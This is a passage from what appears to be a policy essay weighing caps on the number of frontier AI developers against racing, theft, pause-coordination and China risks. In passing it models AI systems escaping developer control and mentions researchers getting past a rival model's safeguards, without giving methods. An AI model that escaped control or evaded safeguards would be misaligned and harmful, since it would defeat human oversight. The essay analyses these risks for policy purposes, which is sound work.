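| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

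Risk rises with the number of teams in both columns, and in every row it is higher when the teams know more. Both results are a problem for a concentration limit, which would preserve more developers and might require publishing how far apart they are. A limit that narrowed the leader's margin could also make the leader less careful. In the second column's case, the chance of disaster is 40 percent with a lead of 0.3 and 80 percent with a lead of 0.1.

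But enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If five uninformed teams lower their enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, they all choose full safety and the risk falls to zero, just as it would if three of them dropped out. Anything that made losing less frightening would therefore make the race safer. An assurance that the winner would still have to answer to courts and voters might do this, and a concentration limit is meant to provide that assurance.

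Extra teams don't always add risk, even in this model. When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, and can take more safety precautions without falling behind. With enmity at 0.1, adding a third team lowers the average risk from 39.4 to 37.5 percent.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, or how much safety slows them down, on the model's scale. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which the teams can't share safety research or agree to stop and no government or thief interferes. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, although in practice a more reliable AI may sell better. For a concentration limit, the most important omission is what the winner does next. If a company builds a safe AI and uses it to take over a country,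 the model counts that as a safe outcome.

### When an extra developer adds danger

Theft is one of the dangers missing from the model. If each developer independently had a 5 percent chance each year of having its best AI model stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten. This favours having few developers, but a cap limiting each developer to 25 percent of computing power could work with four, and the chance of at least one theft would then be 19 percent. A few well-guarded companies might also be less likely to suffer a theft than one careless company.

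A pause is also easier to monitor with fewer companies, because four companies form six pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45. Yet having few companies hasn't been enough to bring about a pause so far. Twelve weeks after the four labs endorsed a slower pace, Amodei was still stating his conditions for accepting a pause. The legal risk explains part of the delay, and China probably explains more.

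However, several comparable developers can check one another, as Amazon did when its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. With only one frontier developer, outsiders would have no similarly strong system to use in testing its claims.

How much an extra developer helps or hurts depends mainly on whether a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of building an AI that escapes its control. With four independent developers, the chance of at least one failure is 34 percent, so if any failure is catastrophic, the risk is more than three times that with one developer. But if the other developers' systems can contain one failure, and only two or more together are catastrophic, the risk with four developers is about 5 percent, half the risk with one.

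In practice the failures wouldn't be independent. Developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so a flaw at one company could easily exist at all four. If the developers always failed together, the risk would be 10 percent however many there were, and the extra ones would provide no protection.

Having several developers also makes it harder to seize power, because a chief executive or minister who took over one company would still face the others. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic suggests that this protection is weaker against a government with authority over all of them.

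A slowdown could also benefit the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company stopped for a year, the leader would have the best product throughout and still be ahead at the end. An agreement that also bound newcomers would stop them from catching up, but one that didn't cover them might only change which companies were competing.

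In August, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that whether regulation protects incumbents depends on what is in it. In an interview Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI companies, "almost by accident". A pause consistent with those statements could, for example, apply only to developers within six months of the leader, so that smaller companies could keep working until they got close.

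An exemption would also affect how a regulator should count companies. Four companies with a lawful pact would act as one in deciding how fast to move, but a regulator using the HHI would still count them as four. The pact could also make a cap based on the FCC's formula too high, because that formula depends on how many companies refuse together. Although a safety agreement doesn't itself deny chips to a competitor, regular private meetings about the pace of development would make it easier for the companies to agree to do so, which is another reason for an official to attend.

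### Whether a limit would hand the lead to China

Amodei backs a pause only if it includes a verifiable freeze in China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Trump is less interested in any deal. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but a week later Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything, because America was leading.

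If the United States slowed its AI development, how long it stayed ahead of China would depend on the size of its lead. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* cites an estimate by Hassabis of about six months and uses a range of three to six months. If American developers went at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year and a three-month lead would last six months. A complete American pause would end the lead in half the time.

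Chinese developers might also slow down, though. To the extent that they learn from American models and published methods, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They also had only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would make it harder for them to pull ahead than to stay close behind.

The argument from China is much weaker against a concentration limit than against a slowdown. If Google had to sell chips to stay under a 25 percent cap, another American company could buy them, and the country's total would stay the same. At the cap, Google would still own about five times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined. But a 5 percent cap would hold each American company to roughly China's total, and the Chinese government could pool its companies' chips in a single project. The argument from China is therefore a reason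 to set the cap high, and a reason to have no cap only if the best models soon need more than a quarter of the world's computing capacity.

The popularity of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter is weak evidence about who leads at the frontier, since customers may choose a model for its price. But it weakens the case for having few developers. If anyone can download a model some months behind the best American one, keeping the number of American developers small will delay misuse by only about that long.

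Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. These are fair questions, and anyone who proposes limiting capability leads within the United States has to answer them too.

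An international agreement would remove the problem, but the United States and China want incompatible things from one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. A freeze at today's levels would leave China in second place, while a leading country has little reason to accept parity. As a compromise, both could stop at the same level of capability, which the United States would reach first. If each side could verify what the other was doing, the United States would give up its lead gradually in exchange for China stopping at a known point.

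### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some people fear an extra developer more than a dominant one because they expect AI to take over AI research soon and think the resulting systems could easily escape control. If progress is slower, a race is less of a worry because competitors have longer to catch up and courts have longer to act. These are disagreements about facts, and evidence could narrow them. METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up research are evidence about whether AI will soon take over that research. Testing whether different developers' models fail in the same ways would show how much protection several developers provide. Watching what Chinese developers do when American developers slow down would show how much the Chinese developers depend on the American ones.

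Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. In the racing model, how much safety precautions slow a developer down is a factual question, but enmity, or how bad it would be for a rival to win, depends on what people care about. Someone who thinks life under a rival's AI would be almost as bad as extinction will accept a high risk of disaster to prevent it, while someone who thinks it would be bad but bearable will want to slow down, even if the rival wins.

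People also disagree about who has the right to set the pace. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei's industry police itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a system based on judgements of how risky each company is. Such a system could reward developers for switching to safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient, but a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it more easily. A fixed number would give officials less discretion, but would sometimes stop the wrong company. Whether that trade is worth making depends partly on how often officials would misjudge or abuse their power, which is a question of fact, and partly on how much unfairness to a company people will accept to restrain a government.
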